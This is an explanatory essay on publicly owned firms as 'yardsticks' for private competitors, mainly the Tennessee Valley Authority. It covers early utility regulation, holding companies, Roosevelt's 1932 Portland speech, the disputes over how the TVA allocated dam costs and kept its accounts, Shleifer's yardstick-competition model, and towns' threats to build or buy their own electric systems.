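# Publicly Owned Firms as Yardsticks for Private Competitors

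## What it means to use a public firm as a yardstick

A public firm is one that a government owns or controls and that sells goods or services in a market. Most arguments for public firms concern their own customers, but the yardstick argument is that a public firm can also help people who buy from its privately owned competitors, by pushing those competitors to charge less or serve better. The name comes from American electricity politics in the 1920s and 1930s. The best-known result of those politics is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to build dams on the Tennessee River and, among other things, sell their power. Economists have since looked for the same effect in other markets. Proposals for a publicly owned developer of artificial intelligence raise the possibility again, though the aim would be to push private developers to improve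 safety rather than lower prices.

### Electric companies and their regulators before 1933

The first electric companies needed a city's permission, called a franchise, to run wires along its streets, and many cities gave franchises to several companies at once. *A Historical Perspective on Electric Utility Regulation* (Geddes 1992) dates this period of competing franchises from 1879 to 1907. *Defending the Public Good* (Morris 2013), a commentary for an advocacy group that Morris co-founded, reports that Chicago at one time had 29 electric companies. The argument against this competition was that electricity is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Two companies on one street need two sets of poles and wires, and each has a smaller and costlier power station.

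In 1907 Wisconsin and New York set up strong state commissions to oversee utilities, and 27 more states passed similar laws by 1914. Each company got a monopoly in its territory, and in return the commission set its rates. Samuel Insull, who built a utility empire from Chicago, campaigned for this bargain. *The Market for Capital and the Origins of State Regulation* (Hausman and Neufeld, 2002) argues that executives accepted regulation because a secure monopoly would let them borrow more cheaply. Bond data for 1910 to 1919 show that regulation did lower borrowing costs, though only slightly.

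Whether customers gained is disputed. According to Geddes, the economist Gregg Jarrell found that prices in the states that adopted regulation early had been 45 percent lower beforehand than prices in the states that waited. After the early states brought in commissions, their average price rose by 25 percent and average profit by 40 percent. Jarrell concluded that the companies wanted shelter from competition. The Knowledge Problem blog post *Origins of State Electric Utility Regulation* contrasts this with John Neufeld's later explanation that the companies may have wanted to protect the return on equipment they had already paid for and could not move to another town. Under either explanation, the commissions look less like protection for the public than their founders claimed.

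A commission set rates by a simple sum. Revenue had to cover operating expenses plus a fair return on the "fair value" of the company's property:

*revenue = expenses + (rate of return × value of property)*

Commissions had trouble valuing a company's property. Jenness (1938), in the business-school thesis *Economic Aspects of the Federal Government's Power Program*, explains that the Supreme Court in *Smyth v. Ames* (1898) recognised the property's original cost as one element of its value. Later decisions largely replaced original cost with an estimate of what it would cost to build the same plant new, less wear. Suppose a company spent $10 million on a plant that would now cost $15 million to rebuild. At a return of 7 percent, customers would pay $700,000 a year based on the original cost and $1,050,000 based on the rebuilding cost, although nobody had invested the extra $5 million. The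 estimate also changed whenever building costs did, so a commission never settled it for good.

Holding companies made matters worse. A holding company owns enough shares in other companies to control them. It could help small local utilities by lending them money and engineers, but it also let a few people control large assets with very little money. Suppose a utility has $100 million of assets, financed half with bonds and half with voting shares. A bare majority of the shares costs about $25 million. A holding company that buys them can also raise half its money from bonds, so about $6 million is enough to control it. Adding another holding company financed the same way reduces that to about $1.6 million. Some real pyramids went further. According to *The Regulation of Public-Utility Holding Companies* (1995), a staff study by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, investors controlled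 five systems in 1931 through common stock worth less than one percent of the system's assets. Between 1929 and 1932, sixteen holding-company systems generated 76.4 percent of the electricity from privately owned plants.

A parent company could inflate the commission's sum by selling engineering, accounting and management to its own subsidiaries, because the fees went into the subsidiaries' expenses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which spent seven years investigating the industry, found profits on such services of 50 percent to more than 300 percent of their cost, so a parent could bill a local company $400,000 for a job that cost $100,000. The parent could also inflate the value of property. The FTC found $1.4 billion in asset write-ups across 151 firms.

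A state commission could inspect the local company's books, but its parent company was usually in another state. In 1927 the Supreme Court held, in a case between Rhode Island's commission and the Attleboro electric company, that states could not regulate wholesale sales of power across state lines. No federal agency filled the gap, since the Federal Power Commission of those years did little beyond licensing hydroelectric projects. State law was often weak anyway. Jenness, drawing on the FTC's survey, counts 31 states and territories that allowed one corporation to hold another's stock, 25 of which had no control over the resulting holding companies.

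### The Portland speech

Reformers were citing a public firm for years before the word "yardstick" caught on. Ontario created a publicly owned power commission in 1906, and Sholdice (2014), in *It is the finest piece of government work*, describes how the staff of Pennsylvania's Giant Power Survey, an inquiry that Governor Gifford Pinchot launched in 1923, used the commission's figures as evidence of how cheaply a utility could supply power. Franklin Roosevelt took a more direct approach in 1929, the year he became governor of New York. The TVA's own history, *The Enduring Legacy*, describes his plan for the state to build dams on the St Lawrence River and offer the power to private utilities only if they cut their rates. The utilities' allies in the legislature blocked it.

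Roosevelt brought the idea to a national audience on 21 September 1932, while running for president, in *Campaign Address in Portland, Oregon on Public Utilities* (Roosevelt, 1932). He began with English ferrymen, who could charge what they liked because a river has only so many crossing places, and with the judge Matthew Hale, who wrote that every ferry should be under public regulation. (Roosevelt said Hale was advising King James, but Hale was fifteen when James died.) He compared electric companies to the ferrymen and thought commissions were the right way to control them. But he said the companies had often helped choose the commissioners, and that New York's commission had come to see itself as an umpire between the company and the customer when it should have been the customer's agent. On holding companies, he pointed to the recent collapse of Insull's group, which had sold more than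 $1.5 billion of securities to the public.

Most of his remedies were ordinary regulation. He wanted companies to publish their accounts and their dealings with affiliates, the federal government to control holding companies, and rates to be based on money actually and prudently invested instead of the cost of rebuilding. He said private companies should, as a general rule, go on running the industry. Public ownership was an exception for places where inspection and regulation had failed. A city, county or district unhappy with its private company should have the right, after a referendum, to set up its own service. He said that merely having this right would in most cases secure good service and low rates, because a community could "create a yardstick of its own". He compared it to a birch rod in the cupboard, taken out only when scolding no longer works.

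Roosevelt's speech uses the birch rod and the yardstick for two different ideas. The birch rod is a town's right to own a utility, a threat that can work while the town owns nothing. Roosevelt expected that a town with good service would never use that right. Later in the speech he named four government power developments, on the St Lawrence, Tennessee, Colorado and Columbia rivers, and said that each would be a "national yardstick". These would be actual plants, and anyone could compare their prices with a private company's. Power from Boulder Dam on the Colorado, for instance, would sell at a price that repaid the government's investment with 4 percent interest in fifty years.

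The threat had some substance. Wisconsin's 1907 law already let a municipality end a company's franchise by buying its assets, and Morris puts the number of smaller cities that eventually built their own networks at more than 2,200, although most large cities that tried lost the fight. But Roosevelt gave no example of a company that had cut its rates because a town might build, and his campaign claim that the right alone would "guarantee" low rates went beyond the evidence he offered. The companies denied that a government's price measured anything. Wendell Willkie, president of the utility group Commonwealth and Southern, liked to quote Edison's remark that a government in business can always shift its losses to the taxpayer. That objection later dominated the dispute over the TVA's rates and accounts.

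### Four ways a public firm can change private ones

People have used "yardstick" to mean more than a tool for measurement. A public firm can influence private firms through comparison, competition, threat and example, and these depend on quite different conditions.

A public firm used as a yardstick gives outsiders a second set of costs for similar work. A regulator, voter or customer who sees only one company's costs cannot tell which are necessary and which are padded. Pennsylvania's reformers, for example, used Ontario's rates to argue that the private companies' rates were inflated. Regulators can make such comparisons without any public ownership by setting what one firm may charge according to the costs of comparable firms, which economists call yardstick competition. Either way, somebody with power has to act on the figures. The Pennsylvanians had good figures, but the state legislature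 still stopped their plan. Somebody also has to be willing to release the figures. When the Pennsylvanians asked the Ontario utility for an official report that was highly critical of it, its chief engineer replied that he had only one copy and sent them extracts from a friendly newspaper instead.

In direct competition, the public firm takes customers from its rivals, or threatens to, and they have to respond or lose them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Yardsticking It to the Man, Then and Now* recounts that when public and cooperative groups began wiring the countryside in the 1930s, private utilities put up "spite lines" to draw off the wealthiest customers. The example suggests a weakness, since a rival may respond only where customers are most profitable. Economists call a market where a public firm competes with a few profit-seeking ones a mixed oligopoly.

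The threat of entry or buyout can work without a public firm, as long as the private company believes that one could appear. After Mayor Fiorello LaGuardia proposed a city power plant for New York in the mid-1930s, Time's *Peace from Potomac* reported a "pronounced change of heart" towards the city by the chairman of Consolidated Gas. That is a journalist's reading of one man's manner, but the threat was believable because Roosevelt, by then president, had encouraged the mayor with promises of federal money. Such threats are harder to make believable now. Much of the countryside had no service in the 1930s, so the companies had little to lose there. Today nearly every American home has a supplier, which would lose paying customers to a public firm, and the Center for Progressive Reform notes that utilities spent heavily against recent takeover campaigns in Boulder and Maine.

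Finally, private firms can learn from a public firm. If it shows that a method works, rivals can copy it without bearing the risk of the first trial. The TVA, for example, worked with appliance makers, shops and some private utilities to raise rural demand for electricity, which let those utilities see up close whether farm families would use more of it. This works only if the public firm is open about its methods and its rivals were held back by uncertainty, since a company that already knows a better method but finds it unprofitable will learn nothing useful.

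When private rates fall near a public plant, any of these could be the cause. *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition* (Emmons 1993) finds that Roosevelt's mixture of direct and indirect competition gave better results than the usual regulation of a natural monopoly, but this doesn't show which kind of competition mattered more.

### Why price is the easy case

Electricity suited the yardstick because households could compare their monthly bills with those in the next town, and they cared about the difference. Lowering its price toward marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, could also raise welfare. Welfare, or total surplus, is what consumers gain plus what firms earn in profit, less any harm to third parties that the model counts. Suppose one more kilowatt-hour costs 2 cents to generate, and the company cuts its price from 7 cents to 2. A family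 that values the unit at 9 cents buys it at either price, so the cut shifts 5 cents from the company to the family and leaves welfare unchanged. But a family that values it at 5 cents buys it only at the lower price, and that purchase raises welfare by 3 cents. Roosevelt made the same point in Portland when he blamed high rates for the fact that the average Canadian home used twice as much electricity as the average American one.

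Even price is not a perfectly simple measure. A utility that charged only marginal cost would never recover what it spent on dams and poles, so someone has to decide how much of that fixed cost to include in the yardstick's price. Still, people who disagree about a price can look at the bills.

Safety records give regulators much less to compare. Suppose one dam has a 1-in-100 chance of failing in any year and another a 1-in-1,000 chance. Over ten years, the more dangerous dam has about a 90 percent chance of not failing and the safer one about 99 percent. Both owners will probably have clean records, so a regulator who wants to use the safer one as a yardstick has to compare their inspections and repairs, which outsiders rarely see.

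The people at risk are also often not the firm's customers, so competition for customers does little to protect them. A household that gets shocks from bad wiring can complain or change supplier, but the town below a dam may not buy any of its power. Economists call harm or benefit to people who are neither buyer nor seller an externality. If an extra $1 million a year on inspection cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion flood from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, expected damage would fall from $10 million to $1 million a year, and welfare would rise by $8 million a year after paying for the inspection. The customers would see only a slightly higher bill. Courts can make the owner pay for damage, but a big enough flood would bankrupt it before it had paid in full.

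A public firm that spends more on safety may lose customers to a cheaper rival that inspects less. The threat of a public takeover works better than competition, provided the people downstream vote in the jurisdiction that would take over the firm. Comparison and shared knowledge can still show that a safeguard is workable and what it costs, which removes the excuse that nobody could do it, but they do not give a private owner a reason to pay for it.

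## Comparing costs: the TVA's rates and the dispute over its accounts

The TVA was the largest trial of comparing public and private power costs. According to Financial History (2022), the Act that created the agency in May 1933 did not rank power against navigation, flood control or farming, so the three directors had to set the priorities themselves. The Act did let the TVA sell electricity to town utilities and cooperatives, which would deliver it to households. Arthur Morgan, the chairman and a builder of dams, told Wendell Willkie that the agency would sell its power to his private companies and leave the retail business to them. David Lilienthal, a utility lawyer who had sat on Wisconsin's commission and now ran the power programme, wanted the TVA to publish its own policy before it agreed to anything. The TVA published the policy in late August, and the first of its eleven points described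 generating and distributing power as "a public business".

The Act also let the TVA control what its distributors charged, and in September 1933 it published the rates. Jenness reproduces the household schedule from the agency's contract with the town of Dickson, Tennessee:

| Monthly use | Price per kilowatt-hour (kWh) |
|---|---|
| First 50 kWh | 3 cents |
| Next 150 kWh | 2 cents |
| Next 200 kWh | 1 cent |
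| Next 1,000 kWh | 0.4 cents |
| Anything above 1,400 kWh | 0.75 cents |

A family using 100 kWh a month paid $2.50, and one using 400 kWh paid $6.50. At 1,400 kWh the bill was $10.50, an average of 0.75 cents per kWh, and the last step of the rate schedule kept the average at that level for any higher use.

These prices were far below what most Americans paid. The TVA's towns charged $1.50 for 50 kWh a month. Detroit Edison, which Jenness thought well managed, charged $2.50, and the Hartford company, which had been experimenting with low rates to encourage use, charged about $2.46. The average customer of Willkie's companies in the region used about 735 kWh a year and paid 5.2 cents per kWh, compared with about 2.8 cents for the same use on the TVA's schedule.

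The columnist Carter Field wrote in *National Affairs* in 1938 that the TVA was originally meant to find out by actual operation which prices were fair and which were extortionate. But Lilienthal based the rates on the costs he expected once the plants were running at their most efficient level, not on actual operation. He reasoned that cheap power would lead families to buy stoves and refrigerators, and that heavier use would spread the fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours. If keeping a line to a house costs $20 a year, for example, that adds 4 cents to each kWh for a family that uses 500 a year, but only 1 cent for one that uses 2,000.

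The forecast turned out well. Average household use in the TVA's area rose by 413 percent between 1933 and 1950, compared with 194 percent nationally. But in 1933 nobody had supplied the valley at these prices, and a private company could fairly object that the TVA was comparing its own projections with other companies' actual costs.

### Dividing the cost of a dam

A generator serves only the power business and a lock serves only boats, but the dam wall and reservoir serve both and also hold back floods. Accountants call the costs of such shared works joint costs, and the TVA could not calculate the cost of its power until it had decided how much of these joint costs the power business should bear.

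The Act left that decision to the TVA's board, subject to the President's approval. The relevant section, now in the United States Code under *Allocation and charge of value and cost of plants to particular objects*, told the board to divide the cost of a new dam at Cove Creek (later Norris Dam) among flood control, navigation, fertiliser, national defence and power. The board was to do the same with the "present value" of Wilson Dam, the existing dam at Muscle Shoals, which the TVA took over from the War Department. The phrase "present value" was awkward for the reformers, who objected when commissions valued private companies' property that way.

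An invented example shows how much the division of common costs can matter. Suppose a dam's common works cost $100 million, its power plant costs another $20 million, and it generates one billion kWh a year. Ignoring running costs, suppose also that the owner has to earn 5 percent a year on the investment it assigns to power. If it assigns 40 percent of the common costs to power, that investment is $60 million, the annual charge is $3 million and each kWh costs 0.30 cents. If it assigns 70 percent, the investment is $90 million and each kWh costs 0.45 cents. Now suppose a private company owns an identical dam, assigns 70 percent of the common costs to power, and needs 8 percent a year because its investors want a higher return and it pays taxes. Its power costs 0.72 cents per kWh. Anyone who compared 0.72 with 0.30 would conclude that the private company was charging more than twice what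 it should, even though the dams are identical and their engineers could be equally good.

No accounting rule can settle how much of the wall's cost power should bear. One could argue that power should pay only for the power plant, since the valley needs the wall for flood control anyway. That gives 0.10 cents per kWh. But the same argument would charge navigation only for the locks and flood control only for the gates, leaving the wall's cost uncovered. At the other extreme, perhaps power should pay for everything, because it is the only product that the dam's owner can easily sell. That gives 0.60 cents. Splitting the wall's cost equally among the three purposes gives 0.27 cents. Jenness suggested estimating the value of flood control and navigation, subtracting it from the total cost, and charging the rest to power, though she admitted that those benefits would be hard to compute.

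The TVA looked into thirteen methods, including an equal split, a split by each purpose's share of the reservoir, and plain judgement. It chose one called alternative justifiable expenditure, which works as follows. Estimate what it would cost to build a separate system for each purpose that did the same job as the real one. Check that each separate system would be worth building, by comparing its yearly costs with its yearly benefits. Then subtract what the real system already spends on that purpose alone. The remainder is roughly what each purpose saves by sharing, and the TVA divided the joint costs in proportion to those savings. The figures for its sixteen multiple-purpose dams in June 1945, in millions of dollars, were:

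| Purpose | Separate system | Direct cost in the real system | Remainder | Share of remainders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 225.5 | 41.3 | 184.3 | 30.2% |
| Flood control | 227.7 | 47.3 | 180.4 | 29.5% |
| Power | 374.9 | 128.6 | 246.3 | 40.3% |

The TVA rounded the shares of the joint costs to 30, 30 and 40 percent, with the 40 percent going to power. It therefore charged power $138.3 million of the $345.6 million in joint costs. Adding power's direct costs brought its total to $267 million of the $563 million that the dams had cost.

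The method is reasonable in principle because no purpose pays more than it would have paid alone. Its weakness is that the first column estimates costs for dams that nobody built. *The TVA Idea*, a well-documented polemic from the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, challenges this column by citing a 1930 estimate by the Army's engineers that a navigation project for the whole river would cost $75 million. If that figure replaces the TVA's $225.5 million in the table, navigation's remainder falls to about $34 million, power's share of the joint costs rises from 40 to 53 percent, and the investment charged to power rises by about 17 percent. The two estimates are some fifteen years apart, so this is only a rough test, but it shows how much one hypothetical figure could change the result.

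FEE's complaint about flood control is weaker. In 1938 the TVA valued its flood protection within the Tennessee Valley at $36.25 million, and by 1947 it had charged $153 million of construction to flood control. But the TVA also counted protection for towns on the lower Ohio and Mississippi, so the two figures do not cover the same area. Still, the General Accounting Office, the federal auditor, told Congress in 1948 that the TVA had not "conclusively substantiated" its flood benefits. The navigation benefits were uncertain too. An early TVA study expected 8 million tons of traffic on the river by 1946, but the actual figure was about 2.6 million, though the channel was not complete until late 1948.

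*Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943), an engineering paper on the first three dams, defends the allocations as approximately correct. It argues that even a large change in the division of joint costs makes a much smaller difference to each purpose's share of the total, because part of every dam's cost is direct. Direct costs do reduce the effect, but only modestly. In 1945 joint costs were 61 percent of the total, so shifting another 10 percent of them to power would have raised power's share of the total by about six percentage points.

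The order of events is harder to defend, because the country had a yardstick for the price of power five years before the TVA finished deciding what its power cost. Lilienthal published the rates in 1933. According to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, a later survey of the agency's costs and benefits, the TVA set out its allocation methods in its first allocation report, which Congress printed in 1938. The Federal Power Commission checked the allocations with help from the Army's engineers and the auditors, but it did not report until 1949.

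### Taxes, interest and depreciation

The utilities also objected that any government plant paid little tax, raised money cheaply and set aside too little for depreciation. Time's *T. V. A. Rates* reported in 1933 that private operators usually made these complaints whenever a government went into business, and that the TVA was trying to answer them in advance.

Jenness compared the TVA's early accounts with those of Alabama Power, Georgia Power and Tennessee Electric Power, three of Willkie's companies in the same territory. In 1936 taxes took between 10.6 and 16.8 percent of the companies' revenue and 3.9 percent of the TVA's. Interest took 18 to 26 percent of the companies' revenue and depreciation 6.5 to 9.5 percent, while the TVA's accounts showed nothing for either. Together, the three items took between 41 and 50 percent of the companies' revenue and about 4 percent of the TVA's. Jenness,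 who set out to treat both sides fairly, concluded that the yardstick was "relatively short" in these respects.

She also tried to compare returns on investment. The TVA had not yet allocated its costs, so she made her own allocation, charging half of the navigation and flood-control spending to power. She got a return of 1.3 percent for the TVA in 1936, against 1.9 to 2.3 percent for the companies. This comparison has errors in both directions. The companies' profits were calculated after interest and depreciation, which makes the TVA look better by comparison. But her figure for the TVA's investment included dams that were still under construction and earned nothing, which lowers its return.

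Lilienthal replied that the rates did allow for all of this. In March 1936 he told Congress that the power business would earn enough to cover 3.5 percent interest, 3 percent depreciation and 1 percent taxes on its investment, 7.5 percent in all. Willkie's accountants used Lilienthal's percentages to work out the result for that year. The TVA's distributors and other outlets had served an average of 15,000 customers, who paid about $42 each. Operating expenses came to $29 per customer. The investment in lines and equipment, excluding the generating plants, was $6.9 million, and 7.5 percent of that came to $34.50 per customer. The electricity itself, at Lilienthal's figure of 0.4 cents per kWh, added $9.68. The total was about $73, so by the accountants' figures the average customer cost the system about $31 more than he paid.

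The accountants worked for the TVA's main opponent, but Jenness thought their method was proper, and the arithmetic is sound. The calculation shows that the rates did not cover costs in 1936, when the system was small and new, though the TVA had never claimed that they would so early. It also shows that the dispute over allocating the cost of the dams mattered little for households. Electricity from the generating plants accounted for only about 13 percent of the cost of serving a household, and the rest was lines, meters, billing and the capital invested in them. If a different allocation had raised the cost of the power itself by half, the total would have risen by about 7 percent. Allocation mattered much more to a factory that bought in bulk. The Monsanto chemical company's contract, for instance, set rates from 0.36 cents down to 0.18 cents per kWh.

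Later figures support both sides. The TVA's original accounts showed a surplus of $612,000 on power for 1936. A later series, which charges depreciation in full, shows a surplus of about $31,000 for that year and a combined deficit of nearly $750,000 for the years up to 1938, so the critics were right about the early accounts. From 1939 the power business made money every year. In 1950 it earned $27 million, a return of 5.8 percent on the investment it counted, after depreciation and payments to states and counties in place of taxes. If the TVA had charged power 70 percent of the joint costs of its sixteen dams instead of 40, that return would have been about 4.7 percent, before any extra depreciation. FEE put the taxpayers' interest cost on the flood-control money at $3.5 million a year or more, about 2.3 percent. Even with the larger share of joint costs, the mature TVA was probably covering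 the government's own cost of borrowing.

A private company might not have been able to charge the same prices, because the TVA paid no federal income tax and governments can borrow at lower interest rates. Readers were still arguing about this forty years later in *The TVA*, an exchange of letters in American Heritage. John Kane, a Californian, wrote that the TVA's top credit rating would save it about $60 million in interest on a $100 million bond over thirty years, or two percentage points a year. James Branscome, whose article Kane was answering, replied that private utilities had so many tax breaks that the TVA would have owed no federal income tax in the previous ten years had it been private, according to a 1974 study by the accountants Coopers and Lybrand. He also credited its cheap power to nearby coal and a large number of dams. His answer on income tax is good, but on interest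 he said only that a government's credit was not sacred, which leaves most of the two-point advantage unexplained.

### The congressional investigation

The dispute became a public scandal because the TVA's directors fell out. Arthur Morgan, the chairman, accused Lilienthal of wanting to charge most of the agency's expenses to navigation and flood control, which would make the yardstick a "subterfuge". Morgan lost his job in March 1938, and Congress set up a joint committee to investigate his accusations. According to Time's *Yardstick Explained*, neither the utilities nor the public knew what equations the TVA used to calculate its rates until the committee's hearings. That was a serious fault in a benchmark, whether or not the equations were sound, because outsiders could not have corrected for its errors.

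The committee was split when it reported in 1939. According to Time, the majority, five Democrats and one Republican, found that the TVA had carried out its main purposes "honestly and efficiently" and that Morgan's charges had no foundation. This cleared Lilienthal of dishonesty, but it could not show that 40 percent was the right share for power, since an honest official could choose any of several defensible methods.

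Lilienthal, the TVA's most powerful director, had thrown the original yardstick idea "to the winds" in Knoxville the summer before the hearings. Field, a critic of the agency, called the dispute a straw man and described days of argument in which the utilities' experts still attacked the yardstick and the committee's counsel, Francis Biddle, still defended it.

The TVA also had a legal reason to retreat. Under the Constitution the federal government could control rivers for navigation and sell electricity that the dams happened to produce. The Supreme Court accepted the sale of power from Wilson Dam in *Ashwander v. Tennessee Valley Authority* in 1936, and Jenness notes that the TVA's representatives afterwards described power as incidental to the whole programme. In January 1938 a panel of three federal judges ruled for the TVA on the ground that it was mainly improving navigation and controlling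 floods. To win in court, the agency had to present electricity as a by-product. But a by-product is charged only its own direct costs, while a private company that built a dam for its power would have to recover the whole cost. The TVA's legal argument therefore made its rates a worse measure of what electricity should cost.

Time's *Economic Peace* gives the power companies' side. They had understood that yardstick rates would be based on the government's "prudent investment", the same test Roosevelt wanted to apply to them, and then saw the government write off large parts of the investment to flood control. Later official explanations instead described the TVA's rates as a tool for regional development, meant to attract industry and raise living standards, and the agency cited growing electricity use as proof that they worked. A historian writing in Financial History calls the yardstick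 "controversial and unworkable" but adds that nearby private companies did cut their prices.

### Shleifer's model

Decades later, Shleifer (1985) published a formal model of yardstick competition that needs no public firm. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* starts from a flaw in ordinary regulation. If a commission sets a company's price equal to its costs, any cut in costs forces an equal cut in price, so the company gains nothing and has little reason to make the effort.

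Shleifer's remedy is to base each company's price on the costs of other companies like it. Suppose three identical companies in different towns each sell 100 million kWh a year at a cost of 5 cents per kWh. The regulator sets each company's price at the average cost of the other two. One company cuts its cost to 4 cents by spending $600,000 a year on better equipment. Its price stays at 5 cents because the others' costs have not changed, so it saves $1 million and keeps $400,000 after paying for the equipment. The other two have the same opportunity, and once they take it, each company's price falls to 4 cents and customers get the saving. The regulator also pays each company a fixed sum equal to the average the others spent on equipment, so a company with average spending gets its $600,000 back.

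In symbols, a company with unit cost *c* earns

*profit = (P − c) × q − R(c) + F*

where *P* is the average unit cost of the others, *q* is the amount customers buy at that price, *R(c)* is what it must spend to bring its cost down to *c*, and *F* is the others' average spending. The company controls only *c*. Its best response, meaning the choice that serves it best given what the others do, is to go on cutting costs until another dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar on the *q* units it sells. That is also where society would want it to stop, since beyond that point the effort costs more than it saves. The companies are identical, so they all end up at the same cost, and the price equals it.

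Yardstick regulation works only if the regulator refuses to give in when a company that neglected its costs loses money and pleads hardship. Otherwise the regulator is back to paying every company whatever it spends. The companies could also agree to keep costs high, which is easier with three of them than with thirty.

The model also depends on the companies being alike. Suppose one of the three serves a mountain district where even the best management could not get costs below 6 cents, while the other two can reach 4. The mountain company receives 4 cents and loses $2 million a year through no fault of its own. Each valley company receives 5 cents, the average of 6 and 4, and makes $1 million only because the mountain company's costs are higher. The mountain company will eventually close or stop repairing its lines.

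Shleifer proposes correcting for differences that the regulator can observe. If records from many companies show that mountains add 2 cents, the regulator adds 2 cents to the mountain company's benchmark. He gives Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, as an existing example of a similar system. It pays hospitals a fixed amount for each patient according to the diagnosis, so a hospital gets more money for treating more heart attacks but not for spending wastefully on each one. The correction is sound when a company cannot change what the regulator measures. When it can, it may have a reason to do so, as a hospital paid by diagnosis has a reason to record more serious diagnoses.

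In Shleifer's model, the objections to the TVA fall into two kinds. Taxes and interest are observable differences, so a careful regulator could add a private company's tax bill and borrowing costs to the TVA's accounts before comparing the totals, just as it would adjust for mountainous terrain. Joint costs can't be corrected this way because no record shows the true share of a dam's cost that belongs to power. Using one public firm as the benchmark raises another difficulty. In Shleifer's scheme, every company is trying to beat the others, so the average cost falls over time. A public firm that faces no such pressure is only as good a benchmark as its managers make it.

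### The case for an imprecise yardstick

In *Yardstick Competition* (1979), published in the Tulane Law Review six years before Shleifer's paper, the law professor Jeffrey Harrison argues that regulators gave up on public yardsticks too soon. He counts direct competition and the threat of entry as yardsticks, along with the supply of cost data to a regulator. He says critics labelled this last form "naive" because two firms in similar circumstances are so hard to find.

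Harrison takes a stricter view than the TVA's defenders, arguing that a public firm that gets its capital from Congress and pays nothing for it is not a yardstick at all, because its prices leave out a cost that every private firm has to meet. Even a public firm that borrows has an advantage, since its lenders pay no tax on the interest and so accept a lower rate. Private firms must also earn a normal profit, enough to keep their investors from going elsewhere. If the public firm's prices make no allowance for that, it will in the long run drive out of business the private firms that a yardstick is meant to prod.

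He concedes that exact equality of costs is probably impossible, but argues that a rough yardstick should be compared with the regulation that already existed rather than held to that standard. This is what he means by a "workable" yardstick. Regulation by commission was also inaccurate, and by the 1970s studies had raised doubts about whether it lowered prices at all.

A rough benchmark can be useful if the gap it reveals is bigger than its own errors. In the invented example, disputes about allocation and capital moved the cost of power between 0.30 and 0.72 cents. That range could show that a company charging 2 cents was overcharging, but not one charging 0.60. The actual figures are less decisive. Willkie's customers paid 5.2 cents per kWh, and taxes, interest and depreciation took between 41 and 50 percent of his companies' revenue in 1936. Without those items, about 2.6 to 3.1 cents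 remains, while the TVA's schedule charged the same family 2.8. The ratios cover all of the companies' sales, not only those to households, and the calculation assumes the worst about the TVA, that its rates covered none of these costs. Still, the disputed items were large enough to explain the whole difference. A regulator with only the two prices in 1933 could not have told whether Willkie's companies were overcharging.

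## Entry and buyouts: what the TVA did to private electricity prices

Even without an accurate yardstick, the TVA could push private prices down if it could take the companies' customers. Herbert Hoover objected to such competition in 1931, when he vetoed an earlier bill for federal power on the Tennessee because he said it would commit the government to "a policy of competition" in place of its proper job of regulation. After 1933 the competition came mostly from towns. The TVA sold its power in bulk, so a town that wanted it needed its own wires. The town could build them or buy the private company's, and the threat of either gave the company a reason to cut its prices first.

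### How a town could threaten its electric company

Many towns had the right to own a utility long before the New Deal, but the right was hard to use. Lines and meters were expensive, and a small town's own power station usually produced power at a higher cost than a large company's network. By 1938 the federal government had dealt with both problems. According to testimony by Wendell Willkie reported in Time, the Public Works Administration (PWA), a Depression-era agency that funded construction, would give a town 45 percent of the cost of a new system and lend it the rest at low interest. The TVA supplied the power, and its Act required it to prefer towns and non-profit cooperatives over private companies as buyers. Neuburger (2024), in *Power and Politics in the Tennessee Valley*, a legal history of the TVA's contracts, adds that in 1935 Congress also let the TVA lend these towns and cooperatives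 money to buy private lines.

A hypothetical town shows how much the grant mattered. Suppose its households and shops pay a private company $100,000 a year for electricity, and a duplicate set of lines would cost $1 million. If the town borrows the full amount at 4 percent over twenty years, it repays about $73,600 a year. Buying power and running the system costs another $30,000, for a total of about $103,600, so the town can't credibly threaten to replace the company. With a 45 percent grant, the town borrows only $550,000 and repays about $40,500 a year. Its total cost falls to about $70,500, and the company has to cut its charges to about that level or lose the town's business.

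The company would probably rather cut its charges. It has already paid for its lines, so $70,500 a year is better than nothing if it covers running costs. But the company may no longer earn enough to repay the investors who financed the lines. The price cut therefore doesn't prove that the company was overcharging, since taxpayers elsewhere paid for $450,000 of the town's threat.

The grant also affects the buyout price. The town has no reason to pay much more than $550,000 for the company's existing lines, because it can build new ones for that amount. If the company holds out for more and the town builds its own lines, the company can only sell its poles and wire for scrap.

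Tupelo, Mississippi, already owned its local network and was close to Wilson Dam, so it signed up for TVA power in 1933 without having to threaten a private company. Knoxville had a private supplier and threatened to build a second system with PWA money. The company sued, but in 1936 the Tennessee Supreme Court upheld the city's right to own a system, and the company agreed to sell. In Memphis, the mayor had offered $13.5 million for the private company's electric system when commissioners loyal to the political boss Ed Crump took over the talks in 1938. According to Time, they demanded a lower price for the system and a cut in gas rates, or "we are going to build a new one". The demand for cheaper gas had nothing to do with what electricity cost.

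### Willkie's fight with the TVA

Two holding companies, Willkie's Commonwealth and Southern and its counterpart Electric Bond and Share, owned the four main private utilities in the valley. Commonwealth and Southern led the fight against the TVA, but before that, in 1934, subsidiaries of both groups agreed to sell the TVA some of their lines. In return, the TVA promised not to serve the companies' existing customers outside the area it had bought. Households outside that area could still compare their bills with those of neighbours inside it, but their company no longer risked losing them to the TVA.

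The truce broke down when the companies found that they could hold the TVA off in court. Preferred shareholders of Willkie's Alabama Power sued to cancel the 1934 contract, and in February 1935 a federal judge in Alabama ruled that the TVA's power business was unconstitutional. An appeals court reversed him, and in 1936 the Supreme Court also ruled for the TVA in *Ashwander*. But that ruling covered only power from Wilson Dam, so the companies could keep challenging the rest of the system.

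Alabama Power also sued Harold Ickes, who ran the PWA, to stop him from financing town systems that would duplicate its lines. In 1938 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the case. The company's franchises were not exclusive, so the towns could compete with it, and a company that loses customers to lawful competition has no injury that a court can remedy. The Court used the same reasoning in *Tennessee Electric Power Co. v. TVA* in 1939, noting that no state law gave the companies a right to be free of competition. It never decided whether the TVA's power business beyond Wilson Dam was constitutional. But the companies now knew that courts would not protect them from competition by a town with a federal grant.

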